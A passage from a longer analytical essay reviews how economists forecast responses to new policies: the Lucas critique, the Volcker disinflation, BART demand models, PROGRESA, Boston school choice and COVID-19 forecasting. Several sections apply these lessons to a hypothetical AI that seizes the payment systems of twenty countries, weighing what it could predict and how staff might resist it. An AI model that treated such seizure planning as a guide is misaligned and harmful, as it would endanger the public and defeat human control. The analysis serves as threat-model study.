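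The public in Primiceri's main model never changes its behaviour, so this account does not vindicate Lucas. The true coefficient on past inflation is one throughout, and officials start with a poor estimate of it from the 1950s. If that is what happened, the episode is weak evidence about whether people notice a new rule, but good evidence of how long re-estimation can take. Gordon objects that the model leaves out oil prices, price controls and other shocks that officials could plainly see.

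### The Volcker disinflation

Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979 and set out to end the inflation. Economists assess such efforts by the sacrifice ratio, which is the percentage of one year's output lost for each percentage point by which inflation permanently falls. Gordon reports that some forecasters in 1980 and 1981 put the ratio as high as 10.

Economists who assumed rational expectations had reason to expect a much smaller loss of output. In the models of Lucas and his followers, a monetary policy that everyone foresees cannot affect output, so a disinflation that everyone believed in would reduce output very little, if at all. Sargent pointed to four European hyperinflations of the 1920s that had stopped abruptly once governments changed their fiscal and monetary rules.

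Inflation fell from nearly 10% in 1981 to about 3% in 1983–84, and each point of reduction came with a loss of between 3.5% and 4.5% of a year's output. At that ratio, a lasting fall of seven points means losing a quarter to a third of a year's output, whereas the highest forecasts implied losing 70%. Those forecasts were more than double the actual figure, but the loss was still far from zero, and unemployment passed 10%.

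The disinflation of the early 1980s did not settle the dispute, because those who had predicted that inflation could fall without a deep recession could argue that the public, after a decade of broken resolutions, at first doubted policymakers would follow through. Romer and Romer (2024) offer some support for this argument. Policymakers were strongly committed to disinflation in 1958 and in 1979–81, and inflation came down and stayed down. In 1968 and 1978 their commitment was weak, and inflation fell little and soon rebounded. But committed officials also keep policy tight for longer, which would lower inflation even if nobody believed them, and there are too few episodes to separate the two effects.

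The best forecast came from a model of the kind Lucas distrusted. In 1982, midway through the disinflation, Gordon and Stephen King used six statistical equations, including a purely backward-looking one for inflation, and predicted a ratio of 3.0 to 3.5. They did better than most because they included a channel that others had left out. Tight money and loose budgets raised the value of the dollar, which made imports cheaper, and oil prices also fell. Much of the error in the high forecasts may therefore have come from a missing variable rather than from a change in how people form expectations, though Gordon thinks the Federal Reserve's new credibility also played a major part.

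### What the sceptics could say

Lucas and Sargent called the Keynesian models' performance in the 1970s "econometric failure on a grand scale". By their account, models of the late 1960s had predicted 4% unemployment at 4% inflation, but the inflationary policy of the next decade brought the highest unemployment since the 1930s. The modellers accepted Lucas's logic more readily than this account of events. Franco Modigliani agreed that policy could change the structure of the economy but objected to the expectations that Lucas's school attributed to people. Others, including Lawrence Klein, Otto Eckstein and Alan Blinder, questioned whether the critique explained what happened in the 1970s. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, the modellers looked for effects of policy shifts on behaviour and generally attributed the models' errors to other causes.

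They had a good alternative explanation in oil and food prices. People cannot easily cut their use of oil when its price jumps, so they spend more on it and have less left for everything else. If other prices and wages do not fall, firms sell less and lay off workers, and inflation and unemployment rise together. Energy's share of American spending tripled between 1972 and 1981. Gordon's equation explains inflation by demand, past inflation and shocks like these. It accounts for the peaks of the 1970s and also for the late 1990s, when cheap imports and energy and faster productivity growth let unemployment and inflation fall together. He has kept it nearly unchanged since 1982. He made the one major change in the mid-1990s, when he allowed the natural rate of unemployment to change over time after the equation had begun to predict too much inflation.

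Oil cannot explain the inflation of the 1960s, however, because inflation accelerated every year from 1963 to 1969, before the first oil shock. It did so as Friedman had described, and this is the best evidence for the critique in the whole episode. Gordon concludes that expectations which jump when policy changes are essential for understanding Germany in 1922–23 or Argentina, but are the wrong model for post-war America. An unprecedented act might well resemble the German and Argentine cases more than the American one.

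Direct tests have not settled whether the critique applies in practice. In 1995 Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the articles that cited Lucas's paper and found almost no evidence that it does. Their preferred test checks whether an equation's coefficients stay constant when the process that drives policy changes. In 2001 Jesper Lindé applied this kind of test to artificial data from an economy where the critique held, and showed that the test often fails to detect this in samples of realistic length.

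Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found in 2003 that some forward-looking models, which economists had built to remain valid when policy changed, were less stable over time than older backward-looking models. Deriving a model from people's goals makes it structural only if the derivation is right. Glenn Rudebusch suggested in 2005 that the critique could be true but hard to detect because past shifts in American policy were modest, and in plausible forward-looking models, shifts of that size barely change the reduced-form coefficients. His explanation would reassure a central bank planning another modest shift, but not one planning a much larger shift.

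The Phillips curve has kept changing since then. Jorgensen and Lansing (2019) quote Federal Reserve chairs Janet Yellen and Jerome Powell, who both observed that inflation responds far less to the state of the labour market than it did in the 1960s.

### Right about everything tried

A planner can hold false beliefs for a long time without seeing data that contradict them. The game theorists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine used the term *self-confirming equilibrium* for a situation in which everyone's beliefs agree with everything they observe, but may be false about actions that nobody takes. In the version economists use for policy, officials choose a policy based on their beliefs, and the resulting data give them no reason to change those beliefs.

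*Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation in the Days of Samuelson* (Cogley, Colacito and Sargent, 2005) compares two models of how inflation affects unemployment. In the first, named after Samuelson and Solow, an extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by about 0.28 points in the same quarter. In the second, named after Lucas, it lowers unemployment by about 0.25 points, but only if people did not expect it. Both models fit American data from 1948 to early 1963 almost equally well.

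Suppose the Lucas model is true and a government always aims for 4% inflation. Shocks push inflation to 5% in one quarter and 3% in another. Unemployment is lower than usual in the first and higher in the second, so the government's statisticians find a trade-off of 0.25 points. That trade-off holds in every quarter on record, but if the government now aimed for 6%, people would come to expect 6%, and unemployment would stay where it was. As in the Fort Knox example, more data of the same kind would not reveal this. In 1999 Sargent used an equilibrium of this kind to explain why American inflation had stayed high. He explained its fall by runs of shocks that dislodge a government from that equilibrium.

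The obvious remedy is to vary the target on purpose. Cogley and colleagues calculated how much this would have helped an official in the early 1960s who knew both models, assigned a probability to each and updated those probabilities correctly every quarter. They compared an official who chooses policy partly to learn with one who learns only from events. The table gives the median time until each official's probability comes within one percentage point of the truth, when unemployment starts at its natural rate.

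| True model | Initial probability on the true model | Years with experiments | Years without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson and Solow | 50% | 10 | 11 |
| Lucas | 50% | 22 | 23 |
| Lucas | 1% | 24 | 27 |
| Samuelson and Solow | 1% | 62 | 67 |

Across all cases, experiments shortened the wait by about two years on average, or 10%. They add little because ordinary policy and shocks already move inflation. The wait is longest when an official is almost sure that no trade-off exists, because he keeps inflation near zero and so produces hardly any data that could prove him wrong.

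Being within one point of the truth is a strict standard, and officials can do most of their learning early. In one simulated history, an official who initially gave the false Samuelson–Solow model a probability of 75% cut this to about 15% within a year, but his policy took much longer to change. The officials in these calculations care far more about unemployment than inflation. A 20% chance that the trade-off exists makes them act much as if it did, because they see little to lose if it doesn't.

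In other respects the exercise makes learning too easy. The official has only two models to consider, knows every coefficient in both, and knows that one of them is right. Cogley and colleagues acknowledge that an official with broader doubts would face a much harder problem. They also quote two opponents of deliberate experiments. Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought that nobody should experiment on a real economy just to improve an estimate, and Lucas wrote that grand social experiments "are best admired at a distance".

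Thinking better or faster would not shorten these waiting times for an AI re-estimating its model, because the simulated official already draws the best possible inference from each quarter's figures. The delay comes from noise and from having only one economy, which produces one observation at a time. More detailed data would shorten it, as would trials on many separate individuals where the question allows them.

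### When old data still serve

Christopher Sims argued in 1982 that economists had drawn too broad a lesson from Lucas. Governments seldom adopt a new rule permanently. The public has watched policy vary for decades and has a rough idea of how likely different policies are, so most decisions, including unusual ones, fit a pattern that people already know. A model fitted to past behaviour remains a reasonable guide for such decisions.

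Eric Leeper and Tao Zha proposed a way to check whether a particular policy decision is modest. They calculate how far the policy surprises it requires would move the forecast, then divide by the typical movement that past surprises caused over the same length of time. The decision counts as modest if the result is between −2 and 2.

A simplified example shows why persistence matters as much as size. Suppose a central bank's interest-rate surprises are independent and typically about a quarter of a point. One such surprise scores one. Four in a row in the same direction add up to a full point, twice the half point that four independent surprises would typically produce, so the run scores two. Eight in a row score 2.8. No single step is unusual, but by the second year the public has good reason to suspect a new rule.

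For larger changes, Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf showed in 2023 how to predict the effects of a new rule from surprises under the old one, without observing the new rule in operation or specifying people's preferences. Suppose that under the old rule an oil shock raises inflation by 2 points and the central bank responds by raising its interest rate by 1 point. Suppose also that, in past data, each surprise 1-point rise in the rate lowered inflation by half a point. To predict what would happen under a rule that raises the rate by as much as inflation rises, we add a surprise of size s to the old response, so that the rate rises by 1 + s and inflation by 2 − s/2. The two are equal when s is two thirds, so both would rise by about 1.7 points.

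With more than one period, the method requires more kinds of surprise, because people respond today to the rates they expect next year. The researcher must also find past occasions when news changed expectations of future rates, at each horizon that matters. With just a few kinds of surprise, the researcher can only approximate the new rule.

The method also assumes that effects are proportional, so that a surprise twice as large has twice the effect. It further assumes that policy influences people's decisions only through the path of interest rates they expect, whatever rule produces that path. Lucas's own model of the early 1970s violates the second assumption. Its producers use past experience to judge whether a higher price reflects demand for their own goods or general inflation, so a more erratic monetary policy changes how they respond to every price.

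*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, from October 2026, shows what economists can now do with these ideas and where difficulties remain. It examines what the Federal Reserve should have done with interest rates over the eight quarters from the start of 2006, using only the data available then. In one version, the Fed surprises the public each quarter. In the other, it announces the path of rates in advance and people believe it.

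The first version called for much tighter policy than the bank chose. But it required large surprises several quarters in a row, and the paper acknowledges that people would be less and less likely to be surprised. The second version avoids this problem but relies on just three kinds of past surprise to represent the announcement.

The advice also depended on how the planner handled uncertainty. The usual method, which treats the estimated responses as exact and picks the best path, produced paths that differed in shape and even direction between the two versions. In both versions, a planner that averaged over the responses consistent with the data recommended raising rates first and then partly reversing course. In simulations, the usual method's typical shortfall from the best possible choice was almost eight times as large as the averaging method's when policy came as a surprise, and three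 times as large when the bank announced it. An AI planner could adopt the averaging method at once, and it would then act more cautiously where it had little data.

An AI planner can use these methods to predict from old data how people will respond to a new act, provided that the record contains smaller acts of the same kind. The seizure of twenty payment systems doesn't meet the conditions. The planner could find many card outages in the record, but it would have to assume that the failure of every card at once has the same effect as many small outages added together. It would also have to assume that people care only about when their cards will work again, not about who switched them off.

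## Forecasting demand for a railway before it opened

McKay and Wolf's method builds a large change out of smaller ones of the same kind, so it needs a record of such smaller changes. When the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway, or BART, was under construction around San Francisco in the early 1970s, there was no smaller version of it to learn from. But commuters there had already walked to bus stops, waited, paid fares and sat in traffic. The economist Daniel McFadden set out to predict from their existing travel choices how many would take the train.

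Planners at the time used gravity models, which divide a city into zones and make the traffic between two zones proportional to their size and inversely proportional to the travel time. McFadden (2002) writes in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that such a model can hardly give a relevant answer about a new railway. His team modelled individual commuters instead. It surveyed them in 1972 and 1973, and again in 1975 when the trains were running.

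### A formula for a new option

The team used a structural model, in which each commuter picks the option with the highest utility. Part of that utility, V, depends on things the researcher can measure, such as cost and walking time. The rest depends on things the researcher cannot see. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) explains, psychologists had treated choice itself as random, while McFadden treated it as deterministic and put the randomness down to the analyst's ignorance. If the unseen parts are independent and follow what statisticians call an extreme value distribution, the probability of choosing option i is

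P(i) = exp(V(i)) / [exp(V(1)) + exp(V(2)) + … + exp(V(n))]

This is the logit formula, in which V is a weighted sum of an option's attributes. The researcher estimates the weights from choices people have already made. *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977) reports weights from 771 workers surveyed before they could use BART. An hour on a bus deterred them as much as losing 91% of an hour's take-home pay, and an hour's walk deterred them as much as losing 243%.

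Suppose driving scores 1 for some commuter and the bus scores 0. Since exp(1) is 2.72 and exp(0) is 1, she drives with a probability of 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or 73%. Then a railway opens that costs the same as the bus but saves her 20 minutes of riding a day and adds 5 minutes of walking. Kenneth Train's weights are −0.0259 for a minute of riding and −0.0689 for a minute of walking, so the train scores 20 × 0.0259 − 5 × 0.0689, or 0.17, and exp(0.17) is 1.19. The three exponentials add up to 4.91. Without needing any data on train passengers, the model predicts that she now drives with a probability of 55%, takes the bus with 20% and takes the train with 24%.

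The formula relies on the strong assumption that a new option draws from all the others in proportion to their probabilities, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Driving was 2.72 times as likely as the bus before the railway opened, and under the formula it remains so afterward. If the new option were a second bus identical to the first, the formula would raise the traveler's chance of going by bus from 27% to 42%, although she would have no new reason to leave her car at home.

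### What the 6.3% left out

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden reports that his team predicted 6.3% and that the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. These figures have become the standard evidence that structural models can predict how people respond to something new. Henderson, for example, repeats all three in a biographical sketch of McFadden.

Train's paper shows where the 6.3% comes from. Commuters could use BART in three ways, reaching the station on foot, by bus or by car. With all three included, the model predicted a BART share of 12.3%, but the actual share was 6.8%. It predicted that far too many people would walk to the station, and slightly too few would get there by bus or car. Train then removed the walking option from the model and the four people who had chosen it from the sample, and recalculated the shares. The results match McFadden's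 published figures to the decimal.

| Way of getting to work | Predicted, all options | Actual | Predicted, without walking to BART | Actual, without walking to BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% | – | – |
| BART, reached by bus or car | 4.8% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
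| All BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

Train was open about this. The second calculation is a fair test of the rest of the model, but it isn't a forecast, because nobody could have known which option to leave out until service began. The forecast with every option included was about 80% too high, which is better than the official forecast of 15%, but not by a wide margin. According to ACCESS Magazine (2016), BART forecast total ridership of 258,500 for 1975, and 131,400 people rode, so its forecast was about 97% too high.

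Even the adjusted forecast, which was almost exactly right about BART's total share, was off by four percentage points for driving and nearly three for the bus. Some of the accuracy for BART must also be luck, because the sample included so few BART passengers that their measured share could easily have been a percentage point higher or lower. Train's percentages imply a sample of about 635 workers, of whom 43 used BART.

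Train looked for the cause of the errors. He tried two models without the independence property, but they still overpredicted public transport use by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the logit model, so that property was at most a small part of the problem. Some of the inputs were wrong. The researchers had described the 1975 bus network by taking a computer simulation of the network planned for 1980 and removing the extra routes, but they had left in the shorter walks that those routes would have allowed.

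That still doesn't explain why the model got walking to BART wrong. The model had to be built as if, apart from times and costs, walking to a train was like walking to a bus. When Train refitted it to the 1975 choices, he found that people disliked the option of walking to BART significantly more. Many stations stood among car parks, which might have made each minute of walking to them more unpleasant, but he tested for this and found no significant difference. Something else that the data didn't record was putting people off. McFadden, who says the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", describes the error as overestimating people's willingness to walk to public transport.

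Refitting corrected this error with one extra number. But that number was available only after the railway was built, too late to help decide whether to build it, though it could help someone planning the next line.

### Paying Mexican families to send children to school

A randomised trial gives a stricter test because it shows what similar people would have done without the policy. David Wise tested a model of housing demand against a rent-subsidy experiment in 1985. Todd and Wolpin (2023) know of no similar test in the next two decades or so, until their own work on Mexico.

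In 1997 the Mexican government started PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families whose children went to school regularly. Payments were about a quarter of an average family's income. In the trial, 320 villages received the programme at first and 186 control villages did not. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, fitted their model only to data from families in the control villages and from families in the other villages before payments began. They then used the model to predict the effects of the payments.

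No family in the data had ever been paid for sending a child to school, and school fees didn't vary either. But a child at school gives up a wage, and children's wages did vary. Take a family with an income of 1,000 pesos and a child who could earn 400. The family has 1,000 if the child goes to school and 1,400 if the child works. A school subsidy of 150 changes the choice to 1,150 or 1,400. An unsubsidised family with an income of 1,150 and a child who could earn 250 already faces that choice, so its behaviour shows what the subsidised family would do. In the full model, parents also plan births, schooling and work years ahead, but the effect of a subsidy is still inferred from differences in children's wages.

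For children aged 12 to 15, the predicted attendance rate under the subsidy was within one percentage point of the actual rate, which was roughly three in four for both sexes. Most of these children would have gone to school without the subsidy, so predicting the change in attendance is a harder test of the model. For girls, the increase measured in the trial was between 7.9 and 10.3 percentage points, depending on the method of comparison. One of the model's predictions was 10.1, and the others were close to that range or slightly below it.

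For boys the model predicted an increase of about the same size, but the trial found a smaller one that was mostly indistinguishable from zero. The gap may be partly noise, because Todd and Wolpin studied only landless families, which left fewer than 500 children of that age in the subsidised group. When they included families with land, the effect on boys was similar to the effect on girls. The model also did badly on children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age, a group that a school subsidy is especially meant to reach. It overpredicted their attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys.

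Todd and Wolpin then used the model to evaluate policies nobody had tried. The model implied that moving the money to the higher grades would increase the gain in schooling by about a quarter at the same cost. They warned that such long-run estimates leave out an equilibrium effect. If enough children leave work for school, employers will have to pay the remaining child workers more, and the higher wages will draw some of the children who left back to work.

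### New school menus in Boston

The researchers in Mexico made their prediction after the trial. In Boston, Pathak and Shi published theirs in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (2014) before families made their choices, so they could not adjust the model to fit the outcome.

Families in Boston rank the public schools open to them, and an algorithm assigns the places. In 2014 the city replaced its three large zones with a separate list of schools for each home address. The average applicant for the first kindergarten year, K1, kept nine schools, lost sixteen and gained three. Pathak and Shi fitted logit models to the rankings of earlier years and predicted how families would rank the schools on their new lists. For comparison they used a rule of thumb that needed no fitting, in which a family ranks a sibling's school first, then schools that the city places in a higher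 tier, and within each tier the nearest schools first.

*How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work* (Pathak and Shi, 2018) compared the predictions with what happened. The predictions included access to quality, meaning a child's chance of a place at a school in the top two tiers if the family put those schools first, and the number of children left without a place. The table combines the errors from 14 neighbourhoods by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root, so a combined error of 15 points means a typical miss of about 4 points in each neighbourhood.

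| Target and year | Rule of thumb | Logit | Rule of thumb, true applicants | Logit, true applicants | Logit refitted to the new choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access, K1 (points) | 26 | 13 | 22 | 5 | 7 |
| Access, K2 (points) | 13 | 15 | 22 | 12 | 13 |
| Without a place, K1 (children) | 30 | 22 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Without a place, K2 (children) | 34 | 41 | 15 | 14 | 14 |

The first two columns of figures are the published forecasts. The logit model did clearly better for K1, but the rule of thumb did slightly better for K2, the year when compulsory schooling begins. The logit model had done much better for access in K2 in a trial run, when Pathak and Shi used data from 2012 to predict 2013 under the old rules. Its error was 5 points, and the rule of thumb's was 31.

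The model erred mainly in predicting who would apply. More children than expected moved up from K1, fewer new families applied, and another office in the school system changed its English test, so fewer children qualified for language programmes. When Pathak and Shi used the true list of applicants, the logit model beat the rule of thumb on every target. The rule's error for access in K2 rose from 13 to 22 because two mistakes had cancelled out in the original forecast.

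The last column is relevant to the reply that a planner can re-estimate the model. Refitting the model to the choices families made under the new system barely improved it, because their preferences had hardly changed. A planner who blamed the bad forecast on changed behaviour and refitted the response model would have corrected the wrong thing.

The model was also overconfident. For the number of K2 children without a place, its 95% intervals contained the true figure in only two of the 14 neighbourhoods. It predicted each school's share of first choices much better than it predicted individual families' choices. It got the first choice of 54% of K1 families wrong, but moving only 20% of first choices to a different school would have made its predicted shares match the real ones in an average neighbourhood. A plan that needs a certain proportion of people to comply could tolerate errors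 about individuals more easily than one that needs a particular official to sign.

The forecasts were still useful for choosing between plans. Pathak and Shi compared eight possible plans in pairs on all their targets. Errors in the forecast reversed 16% of the comparisons, while errors in the rule of thumb reversed nearly a third.

### What an unprecedented act would lack

These forecasts worked as well as they did because the railway was mostly a new combination of familiar attributes. A seizure of the payment systems would also have some familiar attributes. People have been short of cash and queued at banks before, and an AI could probably estimate from past behaviour how far they would walk to a working cash machine. But it would have no estimate of how much they care that an unknown actor has taken control of their money. The BART model lacked an estimate of something much more ordinary,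 and it overestimated the number of people who would walk to BART by a factor of twelve.

The people in these cases also gained nothing by defeating the forecast. Commuters wanted to get to work, and Boston's algorithm made an honest ranking each family's best strategy, which the city told families. People do have something to gain from defeating a forecast once they know that an actor they distrust is behind the event. A bank engineer who thinks the AI is counting on her to restart the card terminals has a reason to leave them off, and that reason exists only because of the plan. The logit formula can't represent this reason because it takes the attributes of each option as given and has no term for who benefits from the choice. An AI could model the engineer as an opponent in a game, but it would need to know what she believes about its plans.

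Stable preferences are the condition most likely to hold. People would presumably want food, safety and their savings as much after the seizure as before it. But the weights in a logit model combine what people want with what they believe. A weight on "my bank has asked me to do this", fitted in ordinary times, reflects people's belief that the request really came from the bank. If they stop believing that, the weight is wrong even though their preferences haven't changed.

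Boston also had the advantage of a public assignment algorithm. The number of places left at a good school depends on what every other family does, and Pathak and Shi could calculate this effect exactly by running the algorithm themselves. Forecasters can't do this for a bank run, because no such algorithm exists.

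## The lockdowns of 2020

In the spring of 2020, governments that had never shut down a national economy told most of their citizens to stay at home. Nobody had data on how people would respond to such an order, but evidence soon came in from phone location records, card payments and daily case counts. Dozens of teams refitted their forecasts weekly. The episode is the closest thing to a natural test of the claim that a planner can start with a poor model of how people respond and correct it as events unfold.

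### Compliance as a fixed number

The best-known early model appeared on 16 March in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), an Imperial College London paper known as Report 9. The team adapted a simulation built for influenza planning, in which individuals infect one another at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. For each policy, the modellers had to specify how much people would cut their contacts. They assumed, for example, that 70% of households would isolate a member with symptoms, and that half would comply with a two-week quarantine of the whole household.

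These percentages correspond to θ in Lucas's equation and stay the same whether ten people died last week or ten thousand. The model predicted that, with no measures and no change in behaviour, 81% of the population would catch the virus and 510,000 people would die in Great Britain. Ferguson and colleagues called this case unlikely and thought people would very probably become more careful without being told to. Ferguson later told the New Statesman that the figure of 500,000 deaths was "never really going to happen". The modellers understood the problem but had no data from which to estimate the reaction.

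The same assumption affected a more important comparison. The model predicted about 250,000 deaths even under the best policy short of distancing for everyone, which was to isolate the sick, quarantine their households and protect people over 70. In that simulation, healthy younger people keep mixing as usual while hospitals need at least eight times as many intensive-care beds as they have. Real people would probably have stayed home more, which would have lowered the death toll, though nobody knows by how much.

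Report 9 assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others if nobody took precautions, and tested values from 2.0 to 2.6. Nine days later, the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team's *Planning scenarios for the next 6 months* (2020) found that 2.8 best fit the recent growth in deaths and intensive-care cases. For behaviour, the team kept its original assumptions and added an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario.

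| What people do | Original assumption | Good compliance | Poor compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households that obey quarantine | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Cut in contacts outside home, school and work under general distancing | 75% | 90% | 66% |
| Cut in workplace contacts under general distancing | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Rise in students' household contacts when schools close | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Rise in their other social contacts when schools close | 25% | 25% | 50% |

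The team could not yet have estimated these numbers from hospital data. It estimated that a new measure takes two to three weeks to show up in hospital cases, and in its scenarios the first measures had started only eight days earlier.

### Who emptied the shops

Phone data arrived much faster. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used them in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* to track customer visits to 2.25 million American businesses. Visits fell by 60% between the start of March and the middle of April. A simple regression comparing each county before and after its stay-at-home order suggests the orders alone cut visits by about half.

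Goolsbee and Syverson then compared businesses in the same commuting area but under different rules. The Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island, for instance, had a stay-at-home order, while neighbouring Davenport, Iowa, did not. Visits fell sharply on both sides of such borders, and only slightly further where there was an order. On this comparison, the orders explain about 7 percentage points of the 60-point fall in visits. Most people had stayed away by choice, many of them before any order took effect. Visits fell further where more people had died, and large, busy shops lost more customers than small, quiet ones in the same industry.

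When some states and counties lifted their orders in the spring, visits rose by about 5%. A planner who believed the simple regression would have expected them to double.

Faster data would not have corrected the simple regression, because the virus had frightened shoppers and prompted the orders at about the same time. To separate the two causes, Goolsbee and Syverson needed to compare places with similar fear of the virus but different policies. The comparison may still understate the orders' effect. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* notes that households may take a lockdown as a sign of how serious an outbreak is. If the Illinois order alarmed people in Davenport, the method counts their caution as voluntary. Goolsbee and Syverson also cite research that gives policy a larger role, including a study that attributed 60% of the fall in employment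 to state policies, although its authors could not rule out that the fall had begun earlier.

An AI that seized the payment systems of twenty countries would face the same difficulty. It could count within minutes how many people were queuing at banks. To learn whether they were reacting to the lack of cash or to rumours about who was responsible, it would need a comparable place that had only one of these, and people in the countries it had left alone would be following the news too.

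### Software trained on ordinary shopping

Companies already had machine-learning systems that predicted what people would buy and were automatically refitted to new sales. Heaven (2020), in *Our Weird Behavior During the Pandemic is Messing with AI Models*, described what happened to software that managed stock, placed advertisements and screened for fraud. According to the Benton Institute's summary of the article, products related to the virus filled Amazon's ten most popular search terms in several countries in less than a week. Futurism reported that one online retailer's system was ordering stock that no longer matched what was selling. The head of an advertising consultancy complained that a system would be optimising for the previous week's demand for toilet paper when everyone now wanted puzzles or gym equipment.

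The software was working as designed, but it had learned from ordinary shopping, and by the time it caught up with one change, customers had moved on to another. Some firms kept their systems going by having staff monitor and correct them by hand, according to an extract published by the Genetic Literacy Project (2020). This fix was quick, but it relied on people who knew from the news why demand had changed.

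Hospitals took much longer to notice problems. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* describes an algorithm at the University of Michigan's health system that issued so many alerts that it threatened to overwhelm doctors. Staff discovered the overload months into the pandemic and switched the algorithm off. Another algorithm identified the sickest cancer patients so that doctors could talk to them about end-of-life care. During the pandemic, it became 30% less likely to flag a patient who needed that conversation. Overlooked patients are harder to notice than unsold stock in a retailer's warehouse because the software generates no alert for them, so such errors can go undetected unless someone audits the records.

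### One week ahead and four weeks ahead

The most systematic record of repeated correction comes from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which American researchers and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up in April 2020. Teams submitted new forecasts every week, and the Hub combined them into a single forecast called an ensemble. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models of weekly deaths over 79 weeks. The score penalises wide ranges and ranges that miss the outcome. The paper compared every model with a baseline that predicts the latest week's deaths for each week to come, with a margin of uncertainty based on past changes.

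The ensemble beat the baseline in every state, with 39% less error overall. Nine of the other models did no better than the baseline. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast twenty weeks ahead in every state, the error at that range was roughly three to four times the one-week error.

Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, a pattern that the average errors don't show. Even the ensemble's 95% ranges were too narrow in some waves. In North Dakota and Florida, they contained the true number less than 80% of the time.

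Forecasts of new cases did worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, examined 9.7 million of them and found that only seven teams beat the baseline at the state level. When cases were growing in the winter of 2020 and in the later Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% ranges contained the reported number less than half the time. In November 2020, this was true even of the ensemble's forecasts one week ahead. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the reported numbers fell outside the range in most places at every forecast horizon.

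Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because reported cases give warning of them. Someone who will die next week has usually caught the virus already, so a good one-week forecast of deaths is weak evidence that the forecaster can predict what people will do. Cases have no comparable early signal, and they reflect changes in behaviour sooner.

### Why weekly refitting misses the turn

Suppose 100 people died last week and deaths have been growing by 30% a week. A forecaster whose model fits this growth exactly predicts 130 deaths next week and 286 in the fourth week. But people have seen the news and started to stay at home. Deaths grow by only 10% in the first week, to 110, then fall by 5%, 15% and 20% over the next three weeks, to 71. The one-week forecast is 18% too high, and the four-week forecast is about four times the true figure.

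After the first week, the forecaster refits the model and finds growth of 10%. The next forecast is again too high because deaths are about to fall. Each update corrects the last error, but the growth rate has already changed again, so the forecasts stay too high throughout the decline. When deaths are low and people relax, the forecasts become too low.

Refitting a model can keep up with slow changes in behavior, but in an epidemic people react to the deaths the model is predicting, and their reaction changes the growth rate. Weather forecasters do not have this problem. "If we all open an umbrella, it will rain anyway," Alessandro Vespignani, who models epidemics, told Northeastern University (2025).

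Only seven of the 28 death models and three of the 26 case models assumed that people would change their behaviour during the forecast period. The forecasting teams missed other things too. The least accurate forecasts of cases came at the start of the Omicron wave, when a new variant was spreading.

### Models in which fear slows the virus

Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, tested how much the missing reaction mattered. They began with a standard epidemic model, which divides people into those who are susceptible, exposed, infectious and removed, and let the rate of transmission depend on recent deaths:

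transmission = β₀ × w / (1 + αf)^γ

Here β₀ is the rate when nobody is afraid, w is the effect of the weather, and f is the perceived risk of death, which lags behind the actual death rate. α and γ describe how strongly people and governments react. The researchers estimated them separately for each state, using only data from before each forecast.

Suppose an infected person would infect 2.5 others in a population without fear, γ is 1, α is 0.5, and f is measured in daily deaths per million. If we ignore weather and immunity, each case leads to about 1.7 others at one daily death per million, and the epidemic grows. At three, each leads to exactly one and deaths hold steady. At nine, each leads to fewer than 0.5 and the epidemic shrinks. Because fear lags behind deaths, daily deaths overshoot the steady level of three per million in both directions, which produces waves.

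This also explains why the Hub's crude baseline was hard to beat. If people's reactions keep pulling the epidemic back towards a steady level, "the same as last week" is a sensible guess.

The model made useful predictions up to twenty weeks ahead and had lower errors than the median of the Hub's models. When Rahmandad and colleagues removed the behavioural response, it did worse than that median and most individual models. This is good evidence that a structural account of how people react can improve forecasts in a way that weekly refitting can't. But the researchers built the model after the fact and acknowledge that hindsight probably helped. They also stopped at forecasts from March 2021, before vaccines and new variants had greatly changed the course of deaths.

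*Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) compared three models on the first wave in nine places, from Bogotá to New York. One used a direct measurement of behaviour, Google's phone data on people's movements, and the other two used only a rule for how people react. No model did best everywhere, but one of the rule-based models often matched or beat the phone-data model, including in forecasts up to four weeks ahead. In Bogotá and the South African province of Gauteng, people had moved about less from early on, and the phone-data model wrongly put a turning point in March or April, before cases and deaths went on to rise.

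Two models could also fit the same deaths but explain them differently. In Santiago, the phone-data model and one of the rule-based models fit almost equally well, but the first implied that an infected person would infect 4.2 others in a population that took no precautions, and the second implied 1.9. A government would have gotten very different predictions from the two models about what would happen if people stopped being careful.

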